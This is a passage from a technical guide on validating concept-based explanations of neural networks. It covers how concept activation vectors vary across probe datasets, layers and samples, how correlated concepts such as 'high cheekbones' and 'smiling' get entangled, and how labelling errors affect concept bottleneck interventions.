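These tests again score the models against the datasets' own labels, so a model could improve its result for "pointy nose" by learning the original labellers' habits. A researcher who can afford 340 human-labelled images should have several people rate some of them, then keep those images out of training and use them to validate the model.

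## Testing whether a label means the same across image sets

If the validation images all come from one dataset, good results on them don't show that the label means the same thing in other images. Suppose raters label "striped wing" in a collection of woodpecker photographs and a collection of duck photographs. The woodpeckers' striped wings have rows of narrow white bars, while the ducks' have one broad pale band. Raters might agree well within each collection because they rarely see the other pattern there. But a concept activation vector fitted to the woodpeckers would mainly represent bars, and one fitted to the ducks would mainly represent a band. Someone who then adds "striped wing" to a photograph of a finch could be adding bars or a band, depending on which collection the vector was fitted to.

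The researcher may not notice this choice when collecting example images. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) points out that plain patches and coloured objects can both define a colour such as red. It recommends using the set that gives the least variable results for meaningless comparison concepts. This makes real effects easier to detect, but doesn't show which set matches what people mean by "red".

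### One network, two probe datasets

The main evidence comes from *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which used two probe datasets to explain a fairly small network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The datasets, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images), both have labels for objects and their parts.

Their first method predicts the network's output from the objects in each image. These were the most important concepts for three scenes:

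| Scene | With ADE20k | With Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |

The second method names individual units of the network after the concept each responds to most. According to the paper's main text, 60 of 123 units got very different names from the two datasets; the supplement gives the number as 69. One unit was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

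A unit might respond to both concepts, but Ramaswamy and colleagues found strong responses to both in only 7 of the 69 units. That count may be too low because the datasets use different names for the same concept. Nine of the units were labeled "bus" with Pascal, and all nine scored 0.0 for "bus" on ADE20k, where buses are labeled "autobus".

The third method fits concept activation vectors. For 32 concepts that both datasets label, the vectors did well at separating images with the concept from images without it, with an average AUC of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal. But the average cosine between a concept's ADE20k vector and its Pascal vector was only about 0.09, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The five values in the main text ranged from −0.02 for "rock" to 0.27 for "ceiling".

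The researchers suspect that differences between the images are the cause. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or animal asleep on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room. They recommend using a probe dataset that resembles the network's training images.

*Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty Aware* (2023) attributes much of this sensitivity to methods that ignore uncertainty. If a probe dataset has no ice rinks, it can't be used to estimate how much ice rinks matter to the network, so the explanation should give a wide range for that concept. Wider ranges would remove some of the contradictions, but they wouldn't help with a concept that is common in both datasets and looks different in each.

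Two vectors for the same concept can both be accurate and have little in common because an object's surroundings often predict its presence. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained a classifier to detect horses, then collected images without horses that it misclassified as horses. They used these images as the positive examples for a second classifier. Across 148 concepts, classifiers of the second kind averaged 74% accuracy, although their training images never showed the concept. The first kind averaged 81%. Some of the misclassified images may have shared real features with horses, such as four legs, so the first classifier may have relied partly on the animal itself. But its accuracy is weak evidence that its vector represents "horse".

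### Concepts that are hard to learn or hard to spot

If a network recognises bathrooms better than toilets, it probably doesn't identify a bathroom by first finding the toilet. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore compared how well classifiers learn concepts and classes. They used normalised average precision, which rewards ranking the right images first and treats every concept and class as equally rare. The median score was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scenes. For the birds in CUB, it was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species.

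They also used another explanation method to list the five most important concepts for each of ten scenes. Of these 50 concepts, 36 were harder to learn than the scene they were meant to explain, including all five for "bathroom" and all five for "kitchen".

The percentages are low partly because real examples are rare. For the scenes and their concepts, the measure assumes that one image in 365 is a real example, so false alarms can easily outnumber real examples, as they did for "hooked beak". The comparison also favours the classes, because the scene results come from a network trained on scenes, while the concept results come from a linear classifier added to a network trained for another task. Using features from a scene network made no significant difference, but that network hadn't been trained on concept labels either. The results therefore show that these concepts are hard to detect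 with a linear classifier, the usual method for fitting concept activation vectors.

People also have trouble with long lists of concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people on Mechanical Turk. Some ticked the concepts they saw in a photograph and used the resulting scores to guess which of four scenes the network had predicted. The others saw only example images of each scene.

| Explanation | Concepts present that people ticked | Correct predictions | Median time per image |
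|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example images | – | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

The paper recommends using no more than 32 concepts. This limit mainly reflects participants' preferences, since their predictions were about as good with 32 concepts as with 8. Missed concepts matter more when people correct a model. The usual CUB models have 112 concepts, and a person who overlooks a visible one might change a correct score to "absent".

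### Different layers and different positions

Even with one probe dataset, a researcher has to choose the layer at which to fit the vector. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, call two vectors for a concept consistent if adding either one has the same effect on the network. Let f be the part of the network that turns the activations a₁ of an earlier layer into the activations a₂ of a later one. The vectors v₁ and v₂ are consistent if, for every image,

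f(a₁ + v₁) = a₂ + v₂

This is almost impossible in practice because networks aren't linear. A common step replaces every negative value with zero. If v₁ adds 1 to a value before this step, the output rises by 1 when the value was 3 but stays at 0 when it was −2, so no single v₂ can match both changes.

Nicolson and colleagues measured the distance between the two sides of the equation for "striped" in a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The fitted vectors were more consistent than random ones, but even a v₂ chosen to minimise the distance didn't bring it to zero.

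The choice of layer can also change the conclusion. Near the end of the network, the "striped" vector made "tiger" and "leopard" more likely. At earlier layers it had no clear effect, although the classifiers detected stripes with over 96% accuracy at every layer tested. To measure such conflicts, the researchers calculated

agreement = |2 × (p − 0.5)|

where p is the share of layers at which the concept favours the class more often than random vectors do. If that happens at six of eight layers, agreement is 0.5. Average agreement over 96 pairs of a concept and a class was 0.87, but for 14% of the pairs it was 0.5 or lower.

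A vector can also depend on where the concept appears in the image. Nicolson and colleagues call a vector spatially dependent if its dot product with the activations is higher for every image with the concept in one place than for every image with the concept in another. In a convolutional network, the activations form a grid that roughly matches the layout of the image. A researcher can calculate the length of the vector's part in each grid cell and map these lengths, called spatial norms.

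The researchers fitted vectors to computer-generated images with stripes only on the left or only on the right. For the class "striped triangles on the left", the left vector had a strong positive effect, but the right vector often had no more effect than random vectors. When stripes could appear anywhere, the maps for single vectors were still uneven, and only averaging over many refits evened them out. If most birds in a probe dataset face left, a single "hooked beak" vector may therefore work poorly on birds that face right.

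The comparison images, which lack the concept, affect the vector too. On the Derm7pt skin photographs, classifiers that separated images of a medical concept from random images were only 50–65% accurate. Replacing the random images with photographs labelled "absent" raised accuracy to 60–75%. But the vector for regular blood vessels was then most similar to the one for irregular blood vessels, probably because both used the same "absent" photographs. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of vectors could support an explanation.

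They recommend fitting vectors at several layers and plotting their spatial norms. Researchers should also report the layer at which they intervene, since the same named change may have a different effect at another layer.

### How much a vector varies by chance

A concept activation vector varies with the random comparison images used to compute it. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, show that its variance falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of comparison images. They confirmed this on images, text and tables.

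The share of a class's images on which the concept has a positive effect can remain unstable even when N is large, because the effect on some images is so close to zero that a tiny change in the vector reverses its sign. Averaging this share over several independent fits helps more than increasing N. For an intervention that shifts activations, however, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend a single fit with as many comparison images as possible.

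Their main analysis keeps the concept images fixed, as do the 500 refits that Kim and colleagues use to discard meaningless vectors. Neither tests whether other photographs of striped wings would give the same result. *FastCAV* (2025) recommends at least 60 example images per concept, based on the classifier's accuracy. Accuracy can level off before the direction stabilizes, so the researcher should check the direction separately.

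### Separating noise from a change of meaning

A test across two collections needs to show how much two fits differ when the collection stays the same:

1. Take equal numbers of images with and without the concept from each collection. Split each collection into random halves, keeping near-duplicates and photographs of the same bird together.
2. Fit a vector to each of the four halves, at the same layer.
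3. Test each vector on the other half of its own collection and on the other collection.
4. Calculate the cosine between the two halves of each collection, and between halves of different collections.
5. Shift the activations of one fixed set of photographs by the same distance along each vector, and along some random vectors. Record how much a class probability changes.
6. Repeat with new random splits and average the results.

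Suppose a researcher does this for the woodpeckers and ducks. For step 5, they use photographs of finches and record how much the probability of "woodpecker" changes. The probability rises by 12 and 10 percentage points with the two woodpecker vectors, by 1 and 2 points with the duck vectors, and by less than 1 point with random vectors.

| | Two woodpecker halves | Two duck halves | Woodpeckers and ducks |
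|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the images not used for fitting | 88% | 85% | 62% |
| Cosine between vectors | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Difference in effect on the finches | 2 points | 1 point | 9.5 points |

Sampling noise alone would keep the cosine between collections well below 1. If both collections shared one underlying direction, the expected cosine would be

√(0.50 × 0.32) = 0.40

The observed cosine is 0.10, so the estimated cosine between the underlying directions is 0.10/0.40, or 0.25. Psychologists use the same correction when they correlate two unreliable tests. The correction assumes that the errors in the four fits are independent and don't favour a common direction. The gap between 0.40 and 0.10, the drop in accuracy and the different effects on the finches all suggest that "striped wing" means something different in each collection. An observed cosine of 0.38 would have given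 a corrected value of 0.95, which would have been little sign of a change in meaning.

Ramaswamy and colleagues don't report such a baseline. Their average cosine of 0.09 would imply nearly unrelated directions if two halves of the same dataset had a cosine of 0.8. If the halves had a cosine of only 0.1, sampling noise could account for almost the whole result.

For an intervention, the effect on the finch images matters more than the cosine similarity between the vectors. Two vectors with a low cosine can have the same effect if they differ only in ways that don't affect later layers. They can also be similar overall but differ in the one respect that affects the class.

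### Finding the cause

The researcher should first rule out a difference in labelling by having the same raters label a shuffled sample from both collections, using one fixed definition. If that definition requires several stripes, the raters may reject most of the ducks that the original raters accepted. The researcher then refits the vectors with the new labels. If the cosine between the two collections' vectors rises to about the level expected from noise alone, the collections had used different labelling conventions.

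If the new labels match the old ones in both collections, the images are the more likely cause of the difference between the vectors. The researcher can select photographs with similar poses, backgrounds and bird sizes, then refit the vectors. If the vectors become more alike, the original ones partly represented those attributes. If they don't, the wings themselves may look too different to share one label, and "barred wing" and "wing band" would be better concepts.

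Ramaswamy and colleagues checked the probe images without using concept labels, so labelling conventions can't affect the result. They retrained only the network's final layer on these images, using the network's own predictions as the correct answers. The retrained version reproduced 75.7% of those predictions for ADE20k and 63.7% for Pascal. The figure was 89.3% for a CUB model and CUB's test images. A low figure means the probe images don't cover enough of what the network learned to distinguish.

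The remaining possibility is that no single direction in that layer represents the concept. To test this, the researcher fits one vector to woodpeckers and ducks together and tries it on a third collection, such as shorebirds. If this vector detects striped wings there about as well as one fitted to shorebirds, the layer has a usable common direction, and the separate fits had relied on features specific to woodpeckers or ducks. If the vector works on the first two collections but fails on the third, it may combine a direction for bars with one for bands, in which case adding it to the finch would add some of both.

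The researcher can repeat this test at other layers, and with mirrored images in case position is the problem. If no layer has a common direction, the network may represent bars and bands separately, or in a way that isn't linear in its activations. The researcher can still intervene with a separate vector for each pattern if they test each vector on the kind of photograph they plan to change.

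## Testing whether two concepts can be told apart

Two labels can effectively name one concept, just as a single label like "striped wing" can cover two patterns. In CelebA, "high cheekbones" and "smiling" often occur together, and Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) found in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* that the concept activation vectors for the two labels point in similar directions. One possible explanation is that labellers ticked "high cheekbones" whenever a smile lifted the cheeks. Another is that they judged the two properties separately but had few photographs that showed one without the other. It is also possible that the photographs are varied enough, but the network still uses much the same features for both.

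In all three cases, someone who shifts the network's activations towards "high cheekbones" could also add a smile. Each cause needs its own test.

| Problem | Test |
|---|---|
| Raters don't separate the two names | Compare their labels with another way of measuring each concept |
| The images rarely show one concept without the other | Count the images with both, either one and neither |
| The model's score for one concept responds to the other | Hold the first concept fixed, change the second and see whether the score moves |

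### Two concepts, two methods

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) compares concepts and methods in a table of correlations. The table below shows how this might look for crowdworkers' ratings of birds' bills and a researcher's tracings of the same bills. The figures in brackets are reliabilities, the correlation of each measure with a repeat of itself.

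| | Curved, rated | Long, rated | Curved, traced | Long, traced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curved, rated | (0.80) | | | |
| Long, rated | 0.65 | (0.85) | | |
| Curved, traced | 0.50 | 0.35 | (0.95) | |
| Long, traced | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 | (0.97) |

Campbell and Fiske check four things:

1. Two measures of the same concept should correlate clearly. Here the correlations are 0.50 for "curved" and 0.70 for "long".
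2. Those correlations should be higher than the ones between different concepts measured in different ways. They are, since the latter are 0.40 and 0.35.
3. They should also be higher than the correlations between different concepts measured in the same way. The "curved" ratings fail this check, because they correlate at 0.65 with the "long" ratings and only 0.50 with the traced bend.
4. The concepts should be related in the same pattern whichever method measures them. This check needs at least three concepts.

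Bend and length correlate at only 0.30 in the traced measurements of the birds. Most of the 0.65 correlation therefore comes from the raters, who may be ticking "curved" for any striking bill.

Campbell and Fiske found that published psychological tests often failed these checks. In a 1934 study, pupils' ratings of each other's courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. A well-known test of "social intelligence" failed because its parts correlated at 0.23 to 0.31 with each other, but at 0.29 to 0.48 with parts of a general test of mental alertness.

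The pointiness of a nose is harder to trace than the bend of a bill. For concepts like this, a researcher can show two groups of people the same faces and ask one group about "pointy nose" and the other about "narrow nose". If people from different groups agree as often as people from the same group, the choice of name makes no difference to the labels on those faces. Using separate groups prevents a rater's general impression of a face from affecting both answers. Campbell and Fiske cite 1920 ratings of teachers in which intelligence and voice quality correlated at 0.63, which the psychologist who reported them considered unreasonably high.

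### Noise can make one concept look like two

Random errors in the labels lower the correlation between them:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

Suppose "pointy nose" and "narrow nose" have a true correlation of 0.9, and their labels have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6. The observed correlation is then 0.9 × √0.30, or about 0.49. A researcher might conclude that the two names describe different properties, although people with one nearly always have the other.

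Dividing 0.49 by √0.30 recovers the 0.9, but it also magnifies the sampling error. With 200 faces, the 95% interval for the observed correlation is about 0.38 to 0.59. After the correction it is 0.69 to 1.08, which is compatible with a single concept or with two that overlap a good deal. Collecting more ratings per face is usually better than correcting the correlation between poor labels. The formula also assumes that errors in the two labels are independent, which is doubtful if the same person gives both.

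Two yes/no labels also can't correlate strongly when one is much rarer than the other. If 3% of faces are bald and 50% are smiling, the correlation can't exceed 0.18, even if every bald person is smiling. A low correlation between a rare concept and a common one is therefore weak evidence that people can tell them apart.

### Counting the four combinations

Good labels don't help if the images never show the concepts apart. Suppose 1,000 bird photographs contain these bills:

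| | Long | Short |
|---|---|---|
| Curved | 180 | 20 |
| Straight | 120 | 680 |

Now suppose the 20 short curved bills were missing. A classifier outputs "wader" for 10% of the short straight bills, 30% of the long straight ones and 80% of the long curved ones. Among long bills, the rate is 50 percentage points higher for curved bills than for straight ones. Among short bills, the difference could be anything from −10 to +90 points, because there are no short curved bills to compare. Assuming that the effects of curvature and length add up gives a prediction of 60% for the missing group, but nothing in the photographs supports that assumption.

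If the long straight bills were missing too, only long curved and short straight ones would remain. The classifier's output differs by 70 points between them, and either curvature or length could account for any share of that difference. More photographs of the same two kinds wouldn't help separate the two effects.

A small group can also contain many labelling errors or too few species. If raters get 5% of the "curved" labels wrong, the "curved and short" group will contain 19 real examples and 34 mislabelled straight bills. With class-level labels, the whole group could be a single species, and researchers couldn't separate the effect of a short curved bill from the effects of that species' colour and shape. They should look at every image in a small group and count the species as well as the photographs. If they can't find or render enough examples, they can still make claims about curvature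 among long bills.

Nicolson and colleagues showed what missing combinations do to concept vectors. They call a vector entangled with a second concept if its dot product with the activations is higher for every image that shows the second concept than for every image that doesn't. They trained networks on three versions of a set of computer-generated shapes:

- When every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally common, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive association.
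- When all red shapes were triangles, but triangles also came in other colours, the cosine between the vectors was slightly positive.
- When red and triangle occurred only together, the cosine was nearly as high as between two vectors for the same concept.

In the second version, the usual test made "red" look important for recognising striped triangles. But the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, so it probably didn't rely on red. The "red" vector also partly represented "triangle", so the explanation identified the wrong concept.

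### Two scores with the same accuracy

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a short argument for why accuracy can't reveal this kind of mixture. Let T be 1 if a bill is curved and 0 if it isn't, and let N be 1 if it is long and 0 if it isn't. Compare two scores for "curved", s1 = T and s2 = T + 0.5N:

| Bill | T | N | s1 | s2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight and short | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
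| Straight and long | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Curved and short | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Curved and long | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

Both scores rank every curved bill above every straight one, so both have an AUC of 1. But lengthening a bill without bending it leaves s1 unchanged and raises s2 by 0.5, half as much as bending it does.

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) presents a test of whether a score predicts its intended outcome with less error than it predicts an outcome it shouldn't. Coston developed the test partly because comparing correlations gives no principled threshold for failure. In her example, a university admissions algorithm passed with respect to gender, but the test could not establish the same for race. A "curved" score would fail if it predicted length better than curvature. A score that consists mostly of curvature and partly of length could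 still pass, because the test only requires it to predict curvature better than length.

### Klein's experiments on text

Klein used language models to measure how much such mixtures vary in practice. The experiments involve no images, so they don't show how common the problem is in vision models.

Klein trained linear classifiers on the internal states of two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, much as researchers do to find concept activation vectors. Each classifier had an intended concept and a nuisance attribute. In the main condition, the nuisance matched the intended concept in 90% of the training texts. Klein used three measures of how far a score depends on the nuisance:

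- The *nuisance effect* is the average change in the score when an edit changes only the nuisance, divided by the score's average difference between texts with and without the concept. It is 0 for s1 and 0.5 for s2.
- A second measure takes texts with the same value of the intended concept and checks how well the score ranks them by the nuisance. Its value is the distance of the AUC from 0.5, which is 0 for s1 and 0.5, the maximum, for s2.
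- The third is the AUC for the intended concept when the test includes only texts in which the concept and the nuisance disagree. Both s1 and s2 get a perfect 1, so this measure can miss a mixture. When scores are noisy, a contribution from the nuisance tends to lower it.

People edited the restaurant reviews, and a language model edited the other texts. In biographies, the model swapped pronouns, gendered nouns and first names. In product reviews, it replaced phrases such as "doesn't work" with "fails". Klein kept an edit only if two other language-model judgements found that the intended concept had stayed the same and checks found that the nuisance had changed. For comparison, placebo edits replaced neutral words with synonyms. The median absolute changes in the scores were only 0.01 to 0.06, on the same scale as the nuisance effect.

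The table shows the nuisance effect for classifiers whose AUC was statistically equivalent to the best one.

| Intended concept | Nuisance | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the service, in restaurant reviews | Opinion of the food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse, in biographies | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative opinion, in product reviews | The writer refers to themselves | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |
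| Negative opinion, in product reviews | Words such as "not" | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |

At 0.83, rewriting only the comments about food moved the "service" score most of the way from one opinion of the service to the other. The same classifiers responded properly to changes in the service comments, so testing each score only on its own concept wouldn't have exposed the problem. A higher AUC didn't reliably indicate a smaller nuisance effect either, as the rank correlation between the two ranged from −0.61 to 0.38.

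The training examples caused most of the effect. Writers refer to themselves about equally often in good and bad reviews, but classifiers trained on the skewed sample still treated "I" and "my" as signs of a negative opinion. When the nuisance was equally common with and without the concept, the average effect was within 0.08 of zero for the most accurate classifiers in three of the four settings. For food in Qwen, it still reached 0.28, probably because the model represents opinions of food and service in similar directions (cosines of 0.65 to 0.83).

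Labels for the nuisance can help even without edits. Choosing the classifier with the best AUC on texts where the concept and nuisance labels differ usually lowered the nuisance effect. Removing the nuisance's average direction before training lowered it further. Together, the two steps lowered the effect by 0.04 to 0.34, while the AUC fell by at most 0.007 on average.

The edits are the weakest part of the study. The two judges showed only poor to moderate agreement on which edits to accept, and two other language models rated 12% to 22% of the accepted "not" edits as changing the opinion, changing a fact or producing broken text. The restaurant edits are better supported, since human labels confirmed 94% of the accepted ones in a validation sample. Researchers need to check image edits separately before they can use the nuisance effect on photographs.

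Some evidence from vision points the same way. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained one classifier on a concept and another on the first classifier's false positives. The two classifiers' vectors had an average cosine of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the vectors for "sink" and "toilet". However, both vectors for a concept were fitted against the same comparison images, which probably accounts for some of the similarity.

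### "Beard" and "necktie"

Erogullari and colleagues give a visual example of steering that adds an unwanted concept. They report that "beard" and "necktie", which often occur together in CelebA's photographs of men, have similar vectors. To test how this affects an intervention, they used an image generator that converts a photograph into a list of numbers and back. Adding the "necktie" vector to those numbers gave people a tie, but also a moustache and glasses. The paper demonstrates this with example pictures, which don't show how often it happens.

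Any of the three problems could have contributed. Wu and colleagues rejected many of CelebA's "wearing necktie" labels, perhaps because the crops had cut off the ties, as with the necklaces. Where a tie was cut off, the vector could reflect only indirect signs of it, such as a man's face. Men also wear most of the visible ties, so few images show a tie without male features. The generator may also represent ties and male features in overlapping directions.

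Erogullari and colleagues address this by fitting all the vectors together, with a penalty that grows with the squared cosine between each pair. The resulting vectors were almost perpendicular, and their average AUC fell only slightly, though the AUC for "young" fell more than the others and the AUC for "pale skin" rose. The new "necktie" vector added a tie and little else.

They also tested removing a concept. They trained a classifier to recognise blond hair after adding a timestamp to 40% of the blond photographs and 0.5% of the others. They also added a white box to half the photographs with a timestamp and 10% of the rest. Removing "timestamp" with the ordinary vector made the classifier noticeably less accurate on clean photographs, while using the perpendicular vector avoided most of this loss.

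Making the vectors perpendicular is a mistake, however, if the network represents the concepts in overlapping directions. Suppose bending a bill moves the activations by (1, 0) and lengthening it moves them by (0.6, 0.8), so the cosine between the two vectors is 0.6. Making the "curved" vector perpendicular to the "long" one means subtracting 0.6 times the "long" vector, which leaves (0.64, −0.48). Adding this to the activations bends the bill but also shortens it by 0.6 of a step. The original (1, 0) would have bent it without changing its length.

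The perpendicular vector is still useful for measuring curvature, because lengthening a bill doesn't change the curvature score (0.64 × 0.6 − 0.48 × 0.8 = 0). A researcher may therefore need one vector to detect a concept and another to add it.

A researcher can find out where an overlap comes from by taking equal numbers of images with both concepts, only the first, only the second, and neither, then computing the difference in average activations between images with and without each concept. If the two differences are no longer similar, the original examples caused the overlap, and separating the vectors is reasonable. If they remain similar, the network probably represents the two concepts similarly, provided that the images don't differ in some other way.

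### Dividing what two concepts share

Explanations of a network often rank concepts by importance, but the ranking is ambiguous when concepts are correlated. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept accounts for, after taking into account the other concepts and the predicted outcome. It finds combinations of concepts that vary together with the activations. Within each combination, it assigns any shared variation to the concept with the largest weight.

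Suppose curvature by itself accounts for 30% of the variation in a layer, length by itself for 25%, and the two together for 35%. Then 10% belongs only to curvature, 5% only to length, and 20% to both. ICON assigns the shared 20% to the concept with the larger weight. If that is curvature, curvature gets 30% and length gets 5%. If length has a slightly larger weight in another sample, curvature gets 10% and length gets 25%. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that the data can't determine which concept should get the shared part, and they describe their rule as a convention chosen to reduce false alarms.

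The rule works well for that purpose. In simulated images where the researchers knew each concept's importance, they measured error from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst). At the layer before the output, ICON's error was 0.22, compared with 0.39 for the best of seven other methods. They also audited a skin-cancer classifier for a microscope-lens artefact that was absent from its training images. When the artefact was correlated with melanoma in the audit images, a linear classifier attributed up to 12% of the total importance to it, while ICON attributed less than 1% in the last two layers.

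In a study of brain scans, ICON indicated that a network trained to recognise binge drinkers relied mainly on the person's sex. Retraining on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated supported this result, as accuracy fell from 60.0% to 53.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

A low ICON share doesn't show that a concept is safe to ignore in an intervention. In the bill example, length gets only 5%, but shifting the activations along a vector that mixes the two concepts would still change the length. The method also assumes that the layer represents concepts linearly. Rane and colleagues recommend following it up with targeted tests.

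### Independence is the wrong standard

Real concepts are often related. Birds with grey wings, for example, tend to have grey tails. A model that left out these relations would be inaccurate. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024), in *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*, therefore treat similar vectors for related concepts as a sign of success. In one of their datasets, each handwritten digit always has its own colour. Each digit's concept activation vector was closest to the vector for its colour, which they count as a perfect result. Nicolson and colleagues had almost the same result with red triangles, but called it entanglement.

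Whether the vectors should keep two concepts separate depends on what the vectors are for. When a person corrects one concept in an ordinary photograph, the correction is also evidence about related concepts, so the model can update those too. Raman and colleagues found that an algorithm they developed to do this made interventions more accurate. But if a researcher wants to know how the colour alone affects the prediction, using a vector that also changes the digit gives the wrong answer. For either use, it is risky to judge the vectors by their similarities in a single training run, because the concepts that ended up close together on CUB varied considerably between runs.

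Some concepts are related by definition. Every goatee is a beard, so a researcher will never find a photograph of a goatee without a beard, however many they collect. Setting "goatee" to 1 and leaving "beard" at 0 would describe an impossible face. The researcher can still ask what a goatee changes among people with beards. Colours can also exclude each other by definition. In Nicolson and colleagues' shapes, the vector for "red" also meant "not blue" and "not green", which is correct for single-coloured objects.

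Klein's standard allows scores for related concepts to correlate, but a score shouldn't depend on the other concept once the intended one is held fixed. In the 1,000 bird photographs above, a perfect "curved" score would correlate with length at 0.65 because most curved bills are long. It would still meet the standard, because it would be the same for long and short bills with the same bend.

To apply this to photographs, the researcher averages the "curved" score within each of the four combinations:

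| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Curved | 0.60 | 0.85 |

Length raises this score by 0.25 whether or not the bill is curved, and curvature raises it by 0.50. Length therefore affects the score half as much as curvature does, as in s2.

Label errors can produce a similar pattern in a perfect score. With 5% of the "curved" labels wrong, only 19 of the 53 bills labelled "curved and short" are really curved. A perfect score would average 0.36 in that group and 0.97 among those labelled "curved and long", which looks like a strong effect of length. Correct yes/no labels can also mislead, because the long curved bills may be more strongly bent than the short ones. The researcher should therefore recheck the labels in the small groups and compare bills with the same degree of bend. Editing a photograph to change the bill's length gives stronger evidence, if the edit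 does not change the bend.

### When to merge two concepts

If people can't tell two labels apart even on images chosen to show the difference, the researcher should merge them under one definition and have the images relabelled. It is quicker to count the merged concept as present whenever either old label was ticked, but this keeps the wrong ticks from both labels. If each old label is wrongly ticked on 5% of the images that show neither concept, and the errors are independent, the merged label will be wrong on almost 10% of those images.

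If the images don't vary bill length and curvature separately, "long curved bill" accurately names what they show, but it doesn't support claims about either property alone. The researcher should still keep the original labels, in case more varied photographs become available. The labels should also be kept if only the model mixes the concepts, since another layer or another model may separate them. Until then, the researcher can shift both concepts together and report the result as a joint change.

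Two concepts should stay separate if they affect the outcome differently, as HDL and LDL do in the cholesterol example, even if they rarely occur apart.

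## What labelling faults do to interventions

The earlier tests can reveal a faulty label, but they do not measure how much harm it does. In a concept bottleneck model, a fault changes what the function g learns to score and how the function f uses that score, so it also changes what happens when a person overwrites the score.

### A correct judgement that makes the prediction worse

Suppose a model tells two species of wader apart by "curved beak" and "striped wing". Both species have beaks that bend down along their whole length, slightly in species A and strongly in species B. The definition of "curved beak" includes slight bends, but many raters ignored them.

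| Photographs that raters ticked | Species A | Species B |
|---|---|---|
| "Curved beak" | 40% | 90% |
| "Striped wing" | 80% | 20% |

If the species are equally common and the two labels are independent within each species, the f that fits these labels best is

total for species A = 0.41 − 2.60 × (curved beak) + 2.77 × (striped wing)

The logistic function turns this total into a probability. The weight on "curved beak" is negative, so a curved beak lowers f's predicted probability of species A, although every bird of species A has one.

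The model now receives a photograph of species A. It scores "curved beak" at 0.4, the share of birds of that species for which raters ticked the label. The wing is partly in shadow and scores 0.6.

| Scores | Total | Probability of species A |
|---|---|---|
| Curved 0.4, striped 0.6 (as predicted) | 1.03 | 0.74 |
| Curved 1, striped 0.6 (beak corrected) | −0.53 | 0.37 |
| Curved 1, striped 1 (both corrected) | 0.58 | 0.64 |

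A person who sees the bend and corrects the value for "curved beak" is right by the definition, but the correction switches the model to the wrong species. With accurate labels, "curved beak" would be 1 for both species, so f would not use it, and the probability of species A would be 0.57 with or without the correction. The faulty label improved the uncorrected prediction, because the raters' omissions carried information about how far the bill bends, but it also made the correction harmful.

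Similar dips appear in experiments. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) simulated a person correcting CUB's concepts one group at a time, using the dataset's own labels. In standard jointly trained models, accuracy fell partway through the sequence, which the paper attributes to leakage. Accuracy rose steadily when training included a penalty that limits how much information passes through the concepts.

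### Flipping labels at random

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured the effect of labelling errors by flipping each yes/no concept label in the training data with a probability of 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%. They did this on CUB and on the animal photographs of AwA2. Their main experiments use independent training, in which f learns from the labels and not from g's scores. In joint training, g and f learn together. The table shows the results for CUB.

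| Labels flipped | Independent: species accuracy | Independent: concept accuracy | Independent: species accuracy with every concept corrected | Joint: species accuracy | Joint: concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.3% | 96.5% | 99.8% | – | 92.4% |
| 10% | 57.7% | 93.8% | 98.4% | 75.2% | 85.9% |
| 20% | 50.3% | 91.6% | 95.7% | 69.2% | 78.4% |
| 30% | 23.3% | 89.1% | 89.4% | 59.8% | 67.6% |
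| 40% | 4.0% | 85.4% | 53.1% | 50.1% | 57.3% |

With independent training, the model loses 16.6 percentage points of accuracy at 10% noise and 51 points at 30%. These losses appear as percentages in the paper, but the model loses 22% and 69% of its correct predictions. On AwA2, 30% noise lowers accuracy by only 9.4 points. AwA2 has about 750 photographs per animal, compared with 59 per species in CUB, so random errors have more chance to cancel out.

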